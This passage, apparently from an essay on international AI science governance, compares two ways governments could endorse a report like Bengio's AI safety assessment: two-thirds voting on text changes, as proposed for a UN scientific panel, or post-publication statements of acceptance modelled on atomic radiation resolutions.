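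Voting would reduce this problem. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while governments were still negotiating the form of the UN panel. Two-thirds of an advisory council's members would have to support each change to the text, and the same majority could approve the whole report. No single country could then stop publication. But a large group of countries could still rewrite a finding, and a government that had lost the vote would feel less bound by the result, which would weaken the main reason for seeking governments' approval.

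Bengio's team could ask governments for a weaker commitment after publication, which would leave the team in control of the text. Each government would say whether it accepted the edition as a fair account of the evidence and, if not, explain why. The resolutions on atomic radiation are a precedent for acknowledging a report without editing it. Some governments would ignore the request, and others would accept the edition without reading much of it. But a minister whose government had accepted it would find its conclusions harder to dismiss later, and a government that refused would be under some pressure to say which conclusions it thought were wrong.
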